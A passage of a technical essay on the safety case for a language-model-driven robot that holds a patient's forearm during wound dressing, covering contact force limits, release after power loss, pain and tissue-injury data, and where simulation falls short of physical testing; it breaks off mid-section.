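# Safety Case for a Collaborative Robot That Restrains People: Why Physical Tests Are Preferred to Simulation

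## What the robot does and what its safety case must prove

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is designed to work in the same space as people without a fence. Most cobots are jointed arms in factories, where they pass parts, drive screws or load machines beside a worker. They touch people less than the name suggests. Gleirscher and colleagues (2020) observed that workers and cobots mostly shared a space but took turns, and that closer physical work would need more complex sensing and control.

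The difficulty grows when a cobot holds part of a person's body still, and grows further when a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses the cobot's actions. Anyone deploying such a machine needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. They must also decide how far simulation can replace measurements on real hardware.

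Ordinary cobot safety measures assume that contact is accidental. If the arm bumps into somebody, its sensors detect the resistance and it stops or gives way before the force grows. Engineers call the contact transient if the body part can move away after a brief impact, and quasi-static if it cannot. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety constraints, compares the separate speed limits for the two types across regions of the body.

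A hold is deliberate, lasting contact in which the robot keeps part of a person's body still, so it is quasi-static by design. Cobot designers rely on unexpected resistance as a warning signal. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023), for example, describes a remote-controlled robot whose cobot arms measure the torque in every joint so that the controller can stop an arm at once when something unexpected happens. During a hold, resistance is expected, so it no longer serves as a warning. The software has to distinguish a patient who is shivering from one who is trying to get away, and the two may produce similar forces at the gripper.

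The word "cobot" is going out of official use. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition of the international standard for industrial robot applications, avoids the term "collaborative robot" because collaboration is a property of the application, not of the robot alone. Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication, expects the change to affect how companies design, certify and market these machines. The new wording is better for robots that hold people, because an arm that is harmless when it passes a screwdriver can still be dangerous when it closes on a wrist. A certificate for the arm therefore proves little about the safety of the hold.

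### Robots that hold people today

Laboratories have already built robots that grip human limbs. The closest to the kind discussed here is Purdue University's system in *Manip4Care* (Koh and Qureshi, 2025), which used one robot arm to lift and hold a person's arm while a second robot arm washed it. In simulation, the system moved the limb to its target in 97 of 100 trials with the person lying down and 92 of 100 with the person sitting.

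A trial counted as a success if the limb arrived within one minute, so those scores do not measure harm. The researchers separately tracked how far each joint went beyond its natural range. The averages were close to zero, but the worst cases were larger. With a seated person and shoulder limits typical of ages 60 to 79, at least one run turned the simulated shoulder about 0.5 radians, or 28 degrees, past its limit.

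Koh and Qureshi's hardware trials used a mannequin whose shoulder moved in one direction, while a human shoulder moves in three. Their model also assumes a passive person and a rigid grasp that never slips. A real patient can pull, and skin slides over muscle, so the trials left out much of what makes holding a person difficult.

Other groups have used robots to handle real human bodies. In *Finding Biomechanically Safe Trajectories for Robot Manipulation of the Human Body* (2023), a search and rescue study, a Franka Panda cobot arm grasped a real human limb and moved it along planned paths. RIBA, a Japanese nursing robot from 2010, lifts a whole person in its arms. Koh and Qureshi class it as a human-operated system.

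With some care robots, the person holds the robot instead of being held by it. *Handle Anywhere* (2022) presents a mobile arm that brings a handle to an elderly person who wants to sit up or stand, and the person can let go of it.

Exoskeletons, which strap onto the wearer, lie somewhere in between. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2014), calls them "restraint type" robots in ISO 13482, its safety standard for personal care robots. The label refers to how they are fastened, as their purpose is to help the wearer move. They can still cause injury, and *Haptic Shoulder for Rendering Biomechanically Accurate Joint Limits for Human-Robot Physical Interactions* (2024) lists bone fractures and damage to skin and soft tissue among the risks of lower-limb exoskeletons. Human trials are also hard to run and raise safety concerns of their own, which the same paper gives as a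 reason why so much assistive research avoids touching people at all.

A manufacturer would find little direct guidance in the main robot standards. Part 1 of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, excludes medical, healthcare and law enforcement robots, along with the hazards of handling, lifting or transporting people (ISO, 2025). Part 2 also excludes medical uses, the healthcare of a person and law enforcement. ISO 13482 covers physical contact with people but excludes medical devices and robots for military or public force use, and a draft revision covers only non-medical robots (ISO, 2024). A robot that holds a patient for treatment is probably a medical device, which would put it outside all of these standards. A police robot that holds a suspect also falls outside them.

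Nobody appears to have published a safety case for a robot that holds a person still. The closest work is a worked example in an ISO technical report (2019), which covers the risk assessment of a restraint type robot and then the design of its safety-related controls.

### From camera image to grip

In a hypothetical example, an adult patient sits in a treatment room with one forearm on a padded rest. A two-arm robot holds the forearm still, with one gripper near the wrist and the other below the elbow, while a nurse dresses a wound between the grippers. The robot is an embodied language-model system, meaning that a language model receives camera images and other sensor data and wholly or partly chooses the robot's actions.

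The nurse says, "Hold her arm, please." Cameras and a microphone pick up the scene and her words. Other sensors measure the position of each joint and the force at each gripper. The language model receives some or all of this data and works out what the nurse wants, whose arm she means and whether the patient seems to agree.

The next component is the policy, the program or model that turns observations into robot actions. In some designs, the language model picks a skill from a menu, such as "grip forearm gently", and a separate policy carries it out. In others, a single network turns images and instructions directly into movements, so the model is also the policy. Engineers can inspect a readable record of each decision in the first design, but may have only a stream of motor targets to inspect in the second.

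A guard is software that checks an action before it runs and can change or reject it, for example by refusing any command to tighten a grip beyond a set force. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) shows how rigorous a guard can be. It writes the guard's rules as executable definitions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proves that the guard prevents unsafe actions from continuing and intervenes no more than necessary. *LeanSafeHRC* demonstrates the guard on an assembly task but does not yet deploy it on physical robots or include risk estimates that allow for uncertainty.

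These proofs cover the step from an assessed risk to a response. If the cameras miss the patient's grimace and the assessed risk stays low, a correct guard will still let the hold continue.

The motor controller then turns the approved action into electric current for each joint. It adjusts that current hundreds of times a second or more, whereas a large language model may need a second or longer for one decision. If the patient jerks her arm between two decisions, the force on her skin depends on the motor controller, the gripper and its padding, and the model can't affect it until its next decision.

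The safety-rated controller is certified and separate from this chain, and it can limit or stop the robot whatever command the language model sends. The consultancy IBF Solutions lists some of the controller's required functions from the 2025 industrial standard. An emergency stop is mandatory and must reach at least performance level c by default, on a reliability scale from a to e. A protective stop, which a safety device triggers, must reach level d, as must a reduced-speed function that keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second.

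The safety-rated controller is dependable because it is simple. It handles speeds, positions, forces and switches, and cannot process a spoken request such as "please let go". Speech must first pass through the language model, or at least speech recognition. For release on request to be as dependable as an emergency stop, the patient or nurse needs a button connected directly to the controller.

### Why a stop can leave the person trapped

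Robot safety relies heavily on stopping. According to IBF Solutions, an emergency stop is intended to end all hazardous machine functions. That is right for a welding robot, since an arm that does not move cannot hit anybody. ISO 13482 uses a more careful term, "safe state", for a condition in which the robot presents no impending hazard. Stopping usually puts a welding robot in a safe state, but not a robot whose grippers are closed around a forearm.

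A robot arm without power would sag under its own weight, so manufacturers fit brakes that lock the joints when the current fails. The robot in *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* had two kinds of emergency stop, both of which held the arms in place. With the software stop, the motors held their position, and the support crew could move the arms by pressing a button on them. The other stop cut the power, and mechanical brakes locked each joint.

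Getting out of a locked arm takes strength or tools. In *Movement Without Drive Power*, part of the manual for a widely used family of cobots, Universal Robots tells users to push or pull the arm hard until a friction clutch in the joint brake gives way. The company reserves this method for urgent emergencies and service, and says the brakes are not designed for manual release. A patient with one free hand and an open wound would struggle to do this.

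Freeing a person trapped by a larger industrial robot brings further complications. A Yamaha manual's chapter *Freeing a person caught by the robot* explains that after an emergency stop a rescuer can push an axis by hand, but must first release the brake if the axis has one, and that a vertical axis will then slide down. An ABB manual, under *Emergency safety information*, tells rescuers to make sure that the arm's weight will not press harder on the trapped person when the brakes are released. Releasing the brakes requires electricity from the controller or an external supply.

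Pausing has the same defect. When Koh and Qureshi's software finds no valid next position for the limb, the robot holds its current position until it receives a better command. This keeps a passive arm from being bent too far, but it prolongs the restraint of a person who wants to withdraw her arm.

Letting go therefore has to be a separate function with its own energy source. A spring could open the grippers whenever power fails. Factory grippers are usually designed to stay closed in a power cut so that they don't drop their load. Opening the grippers also creates a risk, because the patient's arm could jump free while the nurse is working with scissors. The padded rest in the example is there partly to support the forearm once the grippers open. The quantity to measure is release time, the time from the event that should end a hold to the moment the person is free.

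### Claims, evidence and what could defeat them

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers are supposed to start writing a safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. Critics call a badly done safety case "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that only approves a decision already made.

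Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, and evidence as an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument in a safety case is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. For example, a claim about the gripper's pressure on the skin has a defeater if every test used a new gripper and the padding hardens with age.

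Engineers often draw the whole structure as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly developed at the University of York in 1998. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the notation's six main elements. Goals are the claims. Strategies show how one goal breaks down into smaller ones, and solutions are the evidence at the bottom of the tree. Contexts, assumptions and justifications attach to these and record what the argument takes for granted.

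The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Confident Safety Integration for Cobots*, a York project on factory cobots without cages, provides real material for such a tree. Arranged in the notation, its work would run roughly like this:

- Goal: a worker who shares a space with the uncaged cobot is acceptably safe.
- Strategy: argue over each hazard. The team searched for hazards with STPA, a manual method that asks how control commands can become unsafe, and with SASSI, a partly automated search through simulated situations.
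- Sub-goal: when a hazard arises, the safety controller switches the cobot to a safe mode of operation.
- Solutions: the team's validation of the safety controllers, its work on detecting people in camera images, and its virtual and physical demonstrations.

A tree like this is only as good as its list of hazards, and the example tree that Yan and colleagues reproduce includes an explicit assumption that the list is complete. That assumption is questionable for a holding robot, because an engineer who comes from factory work will think of collisions first and may never write down "patient stuck in a stopped gripper". Releasing a person is also missing from the system features named in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), which proposes reusable argument patterns for safety cases that engineers update during operation. The features it names are force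 limitation, speed limitation and hand-guiding.

The top claim for the forearm robot is that *the robot is acceptably safe to hold an adult's forearm still while a nurse dresses a wound in a staffed treatment room*. Five sub-claims must support it.

1. Force and pressure on the forearm stay within limits. The choice of limits is a medical question as much as a mechanical one. A possible defeater is a gripper that sits crooked, so that an acceptable total force presses on one narrow strip of skin.
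2. The robot frees the person on request, on signs of distress, and after a fault or power loss. Locked brakes are the obvious defeater, and a patient who cannot speak is another.
3. A hold starts only when it is authorised and appropriate. The model might take an order from a visitor, or miss that the patient has changed her mind.
4. A wrong decision by the model cannot break claims 1 and 2. This fails if, for example, the guard relies on the model's own description of the scene, because one mistake then disables both.
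5. The evidence applies to the hardware and model version deployed. A new gripper pad can undo it, and so can a software update overnight.

Much depends on the fourth. If the force limit and the release work whatever command the language model sends, engineers can rule out crushed tissue or a trapped arm by testing a smaller and simpler set of parts, without having to predict everything the model might do. ISO 13482 already has a section on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions, so the concern is not new to robotics.

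This separation cannot support the third sub-claim, however, because force sensors cannot detect whether a patient has consented. A hold that is gentle and ends promptly on request can still be one that should never have begun, so this part of the case has to depend on the nurse's authority and the model's judgement.

The fifth is where the method is hardest to apply to language models. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and may change without notice. An engineer then can't assume that the configuration in the treatment room is the one that passed the tests. Freezing the model version would solve this, but it would also mean forgoing improvements, including safety fixes. Otherwise, someone has to decide after every update which tests to repeat.

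Test results alone do not make a safety case, though. Feakins and colleagues criticise recent safety cases for advanced AI on this ground, arguing that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests. For the forearm robot, one such decision is to fit a spring that opens the gripper without power, and a hundred successful trials with the power on would not replace it.

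### Simulation and the physical test bench

Test evidence for this argument can come from a simulation or a physical test bench. A simulation is a computer model of the robot, the person and their physical interaction, in which the robot's software acts on simulated sensors and motors. A physical test bench consists of real robot hardware, instruments and a stand-in for the person, run under a repeatable procedure. The stand-in can itself be a robot. For lower-limb wearable robots, for example, ISO (2026) specifies performance tests on a human-shaped dummy robot.

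Some argue that simulation should have the main role because developers can run it many thousands of times, try situations too dangerous for any volunteer, and repeat everything after each model update. Others reply that measurements on the real machine should decide, because pressure on skin and release time depend on padding, brakes and delays that a simulator only approximates.

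## How holding a person can injure, and what the force limits cover

Engineers usually take the limits for the force on a patient's arm from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that lists how hard a cobot may press on each region of a worker's body. For lasting contact with a forearm, the limit is 160 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 16 kg suitcase. The specification helps much less with the minutes of holding than with the moment when the grippers close, because the research behind it measured when pressure starts to hurt, and the harm from a hold also depends on time, twisting and the patient's health.

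### Why a trapped arm calls for a slower robot

A moving robot arm carries kinetic energy, and some of it goes into whatever the arm hits. In transient contact, part of that energy pushes the person's limb aside and the rest squeezes the tissue. If a table or a second gripper finger keeps the limb from moving away, nearly all of the energy goes into squeezing.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which critical skin injuries occurred at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part could move away than when it could not. It also cites laboratory tests in which edged objects pressed on trapped tissue and ISO's limits were too high to prevent skin damage. A gripper finger whose padding has worn through to the metal would be an edged object.

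ISO/TS 15066 allows twice as much force in contacts shorter than half a second as in longer ones, except on the skull, forehead and face. The forearm limit is therefore 320 N for a brief contact and 160 N for a longer one.

ISO/TS 15066 is inconsistent about how trapping and duration combine. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that it first defines the types of contact by whether the body part can recoil, then adds duration to the definitions 14 pages later. If a robot pins a hand for a fifth of a second and then springs back, the contact fits neither of the later definitions. A hold of several minutes is quasi-static under either set of definitions. But when the grippers close or the patient jerks against them, engineers could apply a limit of either 320 N or 160 N to the same event.

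### From a force limit to a speed limit

ISO/TS 15066 converts force limits into speed limits with a simple model, in which the robot and the body part are two masses and the tissue between them is a spring. The highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(μk)

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the masses of the two bodies:

1/μ = 1/m_human + 1/m_robot

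*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* derives the formula from the energy of the collision. As the robot presses in, it slows down and the limb speeds up until both move at the same speed. The tissue, treated as a spring, is then at its most compressed and has stored an energy of ½μv². A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k, and setting the two energies equal gives the speed limit. If the limb cannot move, it behaves like an infinitely heavy object, so 1/m_human is zero and μ equals the robot's mass.

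*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's stiffness and effective mass for each body region. For the forearm, these are 40 N per millimetre and 2 kg. The effective mass is higher than the weight of an average man's forearm, about 1.4 kg, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it.

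Suppose each arm of the robot in the forearm example has an effective mass of 15 kg. The specification estimates effective mass as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with a 2 kg gripper and 26 kg of moving parts would have this effective mass. If the patient's forearm is free to move, μ is 1.76 kg and the speed limit is 320 / √(1.76 × 40,000), or about 1.2 metres per second. If the padded rest traps the forearm, the limit is 160 / √(15 × 40,000), or about 0.21 metres per second.

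| Assumption about the forearm | Force limit | μ | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to move, brief contact | 320 N | 1.76 kg | 1.20 m/s |
| Lasting contact, but still modelled as free to move | 160 N | 1.76 kg | 0.60 m/s |
| Trapped, brief contact | 320 N | 15 kg | 0.41 m/s |
| Trapped, lasting contact | 160 N | 15 kg | 0.21 m/s |

The 0.60 m/s row shows the result of following the specification closely. The specification lowers the force limit for lasting contact but still models the collision as if the body part could recoil. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* criticises this because it may underestimate the risk to an immobilised body part, especially a neck, hand or arm. For the robot in the example, the permitted speed is almost three times too high.

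The safety-rated controller's reduced-speed function caps the robot at the standard 0.25 m/s, which is still too fast here. By the formula, a 15 kg arm at that speed would press on a trapped forearm with a peak force of 194 N. Thumm and colleagues also object to the 0.25 m/s rule because heavy robots can exceed the force limits while moving within the speed limit.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* also calculates how much each cautious assumption lowers the speed limit for a lighter cobot, the Franka Panda. When the effective mass is calculated for each posture and direction of movement, the average limit for a free forearm is 1.69 m/s. Using the specification's fixed estimate of mass lowers the limit to 78 percent of that value. Assuming that the forearm may also be trapped lowers it to 20 percent, or about 0.34 m/s. If the robot cannot detect which part of the body it might touch, the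 limit has to be set for the face, which lowers it to about 0.10 m/s.

Slowing a robot down is expensive in a factory. But approaching a patient's arm at 0.10 m/s instead of 0.34 m/s adds only a few seconds, so the forearm robot might as well use the slowest speed.

Software can also change the calculation by making a robot yield as if it were lighter. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that does this and demonstrated it in simulation. If it made the 15 kg arm behave like a 5 kg one, the trapped limit would rise from 0.21 to 0.36 m/s. But saving a few seconds does not justify making the patient's safety depend on that software working correctly at the moment of contact.

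A speed limit, however, does not protect the person once the gripper has closed. The derivation includes only the energy that the moving mass brings to the collision. It holds only if no outside force acts on the two bodies, and a motor that keeps pushing is an outside force. Even a gripper that closes at one centimetre per second can crush a wrist if its motor is strong enough, so the controller has to limit the gripping force directly during the hold.

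### How far measured forces depart from the formula

Kirschner and colleagues compared the formula with measurements on four commercial cobots. They ran each robot into an instrument that imitates the stiffness of a body part and records the force. The limit for a brief contact with a hand is 280 N. If engineers treat a trapped hand as free to move, the formula permits speeds of about 1.25 m/s or more. The team expected forces at those speeds to exceed 500 N, the most the instrument could take, so they did not run those tests.

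They then treated the hand as immovable, which lowered the calculated speeds to between 0.28 and 0.40 m/s. The measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 N. The highest came from a Techman TM5 and was 147 N above the limit that the calculated speed should have kept it under. The same robot at the same speed produced 292 N at another point in its workspace. For a person's back, the formula mostly overestimated the force, by over 100 N.

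A better model would need to include how quickly the robot senses contact and how far it travels while braking, both of which vary with its posture. Kirschner and colleagues advise against relying on the formula for these contacts and propose maps of measured forces instead. ISO/TS 15066 has no separate model for lasting contact with a trapped limb, so engineers have to measure.

The formula can be too strict for a padded robot. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) tested cobots with a soft, touch-sensitive cover. When the cover triggered the emergency stop, the cobots could move at 0.45 m/s in a clamping test where the formula permitted 0.13 m/s. The forearm robot could use the softness but not the automatic stop, because its job requires touching the patient.

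### Where the limits come from

Much of the evidence behind ISO/TS 15066 comes from a University of Mainz study that Melia and colleagues describe in *Pressure pain thresholds*. They tested 100 healthy people, 57 of them men, aged 18 to 66. A device pressed a probe three times against each of 29 sites on the body, while a thin film measured how the pressure varied under the probe. The researchers recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain.

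The German statutory accident insurers' association, DGUV, wanted the data for workplace safety, and its *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* describes clamping as an unwanted event. Its *Pain threshold map* adds that a rigid rig fixed the test points in place on seated or standing volunteers. The volunteers therefore could not struggle, and DGUV did not need data on what would happen if they did.

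According to Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the Mainz results support the specification's pressure limits for small, fairly hard contact surfaces. The force limits for blunt contact, such as 160 N for the forearm, came instead from a survey of older literature and were meant to be preliminary.

Behrens and colleagues, mostly from the Fraunhofer institute and the university in Magdeburg, set out to replace those limits. They tested 112 healthy volunteers of working age at 28 body sites. To imitate pinching, an operator turned a crank that drove a rod into the skin at one millimetre per second. When volunteers felt slight pain, they pressed a switch that made the rod spring back. To imitate impacts, the team swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg at the body, a little faster each time, until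 the volunteer said it hurt.

Straps and vacuum cushions kept the limb still. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles before a blow. The study's doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because of the nerves nearby, and the proposed neck limits are estimates based on the temple.

For forearm muscle, Behrens and colleagues propose limits of 100 N for pinching and 170 N for impact, compared with ISO's 160 N and 320 N. Nobody in the Fraunhofer study suffered even a slight injury, so the lower limits concern pain. Pain matters in itself for a patient who must keep still for several minutes, and it is also a likely reason for her to start pulling.

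"Pain limit" is a misleading name for these numbers. Behrens and colleagues set theirs at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, the same percentile behind ISO's pressure limits, so three out of four people would feel pain by the time the load reached the limit. According to the statistical model they fitted to their forearm data, about 95 percent of people would feel pain at ISO's 160 N. To spare nine out of ten people any pain, the force would have to stay near 42 N. These figures apply to a foam pad 3 cm wide and a group that is 70 percent male. A larger pad would spread the load and raise the force at which people feel pain, while a group with more women would lower it.

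The pain data also vary a good deal between laboratories. Behrens and colleagues tested 11 of their 112 volunteers with the same type of probe as the Mainz team and compared the pressures at the 90th percentile. For forearm muscle, the Mainz team had found 251 N per square centimetre, while Behrens and colleagues found 83. For the abdomen, the figures were 335 and 49. Behrens and colleagues pointed out that such a high abdominal pressure does not fit the force of only 36 N that the Mainz team reported at the same site.

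Their results were, on average, much closer to those in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019), which tested 90 Korean men at 15 sites. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a study of 37 volunteers, also found considerable differences between studies and attributed them to different contact conditions.

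Engineers disagree about whether pain is the right limit. Demaitre (2016), in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research*, reported the worry that a pain limit would make factory robots too slow to be useful. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising and swelling begin at roughly three times the load that first causes pain. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, 40 men began to feel pain at average forces of 24 to 107 N, depending on the body site, and could bear between 90 and 430 N.

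The argument for higher limits is reasonable for accidental bumps in a factory, where the pain is brief and the force is still some way below what would injure. It does not apply to holding a person, because these studies measured the difference between painful and injurious force over seconds. Longer contact can damage tissue at forces that would not hurt at all in a quick test.

### What minutes of pressure do to an arm

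Living tissue needs a steady supply of blood, which outside pressure can cut off. Blood pressure in the main artery of the arm peaks at about 120 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), or 1.6 N per square centimetre. In the smallest vessels, it is about 30 mmHg, or 0.4 N per square centimetre. Behrens and colleagues' limit for pinching forearm muscle with a small hard block is 50 N per square centimetre, about 30 times the peak pressure in the artery. That may be acceptable for a second or two, since the blood returns when the pressure ends.

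A wide gripper pad lowers the pressure on the arm, but perhaps not enough to prevent injury. Suppose each pad touches 50 square centimetres of the forearm. A grip of 160 N then produces an average pressure of 3.2 N per square centimetre, or 240 mmHg. Surgeons use about the same pressure in a tourniquet to stop blood flow to an arm, and they usually try to release it within about two hours because muscle and nerves begin to be damaged.

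The comparison with a tourniquet is imperfect because a tourniquet squeezes the limb from all sides, whereas two flat pads leave some vessels open between them. But pads rarely press evenly, and the pressure under one edge could be several times the average. A healthy adult would probably come through a ten-minute dressing with red marks and a sore arm, but a patient with diseased arteries would be injured more easily.

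The grip would have to be only about 20 N to keep the average pressure on the arm near the blood pressure in the smallest vessels. This is a cautious target, since tissue can tolerate reduced blood flow for a while. But if the pads have a friction coefficient of 0.5, a 20 N grip resists a pull of only 20 N, and almost any adult can pull harder than that. It may be impossible to hold a determined patient with flat pads and still leave the blood flowing.

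A better design would be a cradle that encloses the forearm loosely and presses only when the patient moves against it. But the pressure would then depend on the patient's behaviour, so a test with a passive dummy arm would reveal little about how hard the cradle presses.

Nerves are vulnerable where they run close to bone. Tight handcuffs, for example, can press on a branch of the radial nerve at the wrist and leave the back of the hand and thumb numb, sometimes for months. One of the robot's grippers sits near the same place and the other just below the elbow, where the ulnar nerve passes close to the surface. The Fraunhofer study included a site over a nerve in the arm and proposed a pinching limit of 80 N there. Its volunteers released the load at the onset of pain, so the study could not measure how long a nerve tolerates pressure. A compressed nerve can also go numb, so the patient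 may not feel the pain that would warn of an injury.

The longest holds would come from faults. If a power failure locks the grippers and nobody can open them, a ten-minute hold may last an hour. Prolonged compression can make the muscles swell inside the tough sheaths that surround them, which raises the pressure further and can cut off the blood supply. This condition, compartment syndrome, may need emergency surgery. It is unlikely after a routine dressing, but it gives the manufacturer a medical reason to limit how long it takes to release a person, as well as the force.

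### Twisting, breathing and fragile bodies

A struggling patient adds loads that the limits do not cover. ISO/TS 15066 limits force and pressure at the skin, but not the turning force on a joint, which grows with the joint's distance from the point of contact. If the gripper pushes sideways on the wrist with 160 N and the elbow is 25 cm away, the elbow must resist 40 newton-metres, about the same as with a 16 kg weight hanging from the wrist of an outstretched forearm. The contact force would be exactly at the skin limit, but it would still strain the elbow's ligaments.

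The patient's own movement can also supply the force. If she faints or tries to stand while both grippers hold her forearm, her body moves while her forearm stays fixed. Her shoulder then takes much of the load and can dislocate. The grippers' force sensors would detect a strong pull but not the angle of her shoulder. In the worst runs of the Purdue simulations, a limb ended up well past its natural range, even though the simulated person was passive.

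Robots that hold the trunk would raise a more serious problem. A person breathes by expanding the chest and lowering the diaphragm into the abdomen, and steady pressure on the chest or abdomen makes this harder. People have died while police or hospital staff restrained them, often face down and with weight on the back. Doctors dispute how much body position, pressure, exertion and drugs each contribute to such deaths. The practical advice is less controversial. Staff learn to keep weight off the neck, chest and back, and to watch the person's breathing.

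ISO's limit for lasting contact with the chest is 140 N, about the weight of 14 kg. That limit concerns pain under a small area of skin, not whether a frightened person who is short of breath can breathe against the load for five minutes. The forearm robot should not touch the chest at all, and its safety case would have to show that its arms cannot come to rest there if the patient slumps forward.

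Patients also differ from the volunteers in the pain studies. Behrens and colleagues accepted people aged 16 to 67 and excluded anyone whose health could cause complications or bias the results. People who need wounds dressed are often older and sicker. Fragile skin can tear when a gripper slides across it with a force that would not mark a younger person's arm. Osteoporosis weakens bone, and a firm grip can leave a large bruise on someone taking blood thinners. Patients who are sedated, or who have nerve damage in the arm from diabetes, may feel no pain, so a limit based on pain offers them little protection.

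Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, argue that acceptable limits depend on the user, citing the example of a robot working near a premature baby's head or airway. They want every safety claim to specify its intended users and permitted types of contact. They also say that clamping needs criteria beyond those for blunt impact and sustained contact. For the forearm robot, "an adult" is therefore too broad a description of the patient. The manufacturer could exclude people with fragile skin or poor circulation, but that would rule out many of the people who most need their wounds dressed.

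### Which standards would apply to the forearm robot

According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066, unchanged, in Annex M of Part 2. The forearm limits therefore stayed at 160 and 320 N, three years after the Fraunhofer study proposed lower ones. ISO/TS 15066 remains the usual reference, and a future revision will keep the same document number.

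The review also notes that current standards contain little about sustained contact. It calls for new methods to assess strain, discomfort and overuse injuries during tasks such as guiding a person or carrying an object together. Those tasks are gentler than restraint because the person can usually let go.

The forearm robot is probably a medical device, which would put it outside both ISO 10218 and ISO 13482. ISO/TS 15066 only supplements the industrial standards, so its limits would not bind the manufacturer either. General medical standards would apply instead, mainly ISO 14971, on managing the risks of medical devices, and IEC 60601-1, on the safety of medical electrical equipment. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to identify hazards and set its own criteria for acceptable risk. A manufacturer could use the 160 N limit from the industrial table, but it would have to explain why a figure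 meant for accidental contact with healthy workers suits the deliberate restraint of a patient.

The safety case would do better to set separate limits for separate harms. The force at the moment of closing could stay below the Fraunhofer figure of 100 N. At an approach speed of 0.10 m/s, the formula predicts a peak of about 77 N for the 15 kg arm, although Kirschner and colleagues' results show that only a measurement could confirm it. The hold would need a much lower pressure limit, tied to a maximum duration, and a separate limit on the turning force at the elbow and shoulder. Doctors would have to help choose these limits, and some of the limits would require new studies on people, with loads that last for minutes and volunteers who are not all young and healthy.

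## Where a simulation of a held person goes wrong

Engineers can measure how hard the robot squeezes a forearm by closing the gripper on an instrument, or they can calculate the force in a simulator. The simulator renders a camera image of the patient, and the language model decides what to do. Simulated motors then move the grippers, a physics engine calculates the contact forces, and the simulated forearm deforms. The simulated patient may react, and the simulator renders the next image.

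Each step involves approximations, and an error in one step affects the next. If the calculated force is too low, the simulated patient stays calm, the next image shows a calm patient, and nothing in it prompts the language model to let go. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned behaviour, points out that physical dynamics can amplify a failure of perception, planning or control before anything corrects it.

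### What the language model sees, and how late it acts

A simulator draws its images from the geometry of the scene, so it can show the gripper hiding the wound or the forearm hiding the lower gripper pad. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for training robot hands, lists blocked views as one of the field's basic difficulties, because the working hand gets in the camera's way. A simulated image includes an obstruction only if somebody has modelled it, so the scene must include details such as a nurse leaning across the patient, a loose sleeve and a trailing bandage.

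Skin and faces are harder to render than obstructions. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the published simulation closest to the forearm robot. Its simulated robot touches, pushes and scrubs a patient lying in bed, whose soft tissue deforms under the contact. But the camera images show a separate skin whose shape depends only on the patient's joint angles, so the robot can press into the forearm without the image showing a dent. A language model monitoring the images for dented or whitening skin would have nothing to detect, which weakens any claim that the robot releases a patient who shows signs of distress.

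The simulated camera is also an approximation. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated robot tasks and their real counterparts, estimated the simulated cameras' parameters from videos of the real scene. A slightly wrong viewpoint makes little difference when a robot has to find a forearm, but it could matter more when the model has to judge whether a pad is resting on the wrist bone.

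Delay is a simpler problem, but it is easy to overlook. A simulator can pause its clock while the language model computes, which also freezes the simulated patient, but a real patient would keep moving. Even at 10 mm per second, her arm would move 4 mm in 0.4 seconds and 20 mm during a two-second decision.

One controller that He and colleagues tested worked out possible movements from a single image taken at the start of the task, and a language model chose among them. The controller did not update the target's position afterwards. The simulated patient never moved on her own, so the outdated image mattered less than it would in a treatment room.

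Developers can account for the delay by keeping the simulated clock running and inserting delays measured on the real system. They need to include the slowest responses as well as the average, because a model that usually responds in one second but takes twenty when the network fails could keep a patient trapped for twenty seconds.

### From motor command to grip

In a simple simulation, a motor produces exactly the commanded force. Real motors drive the gripper through gears, which add friction and backlash, the small play between gear teeth.

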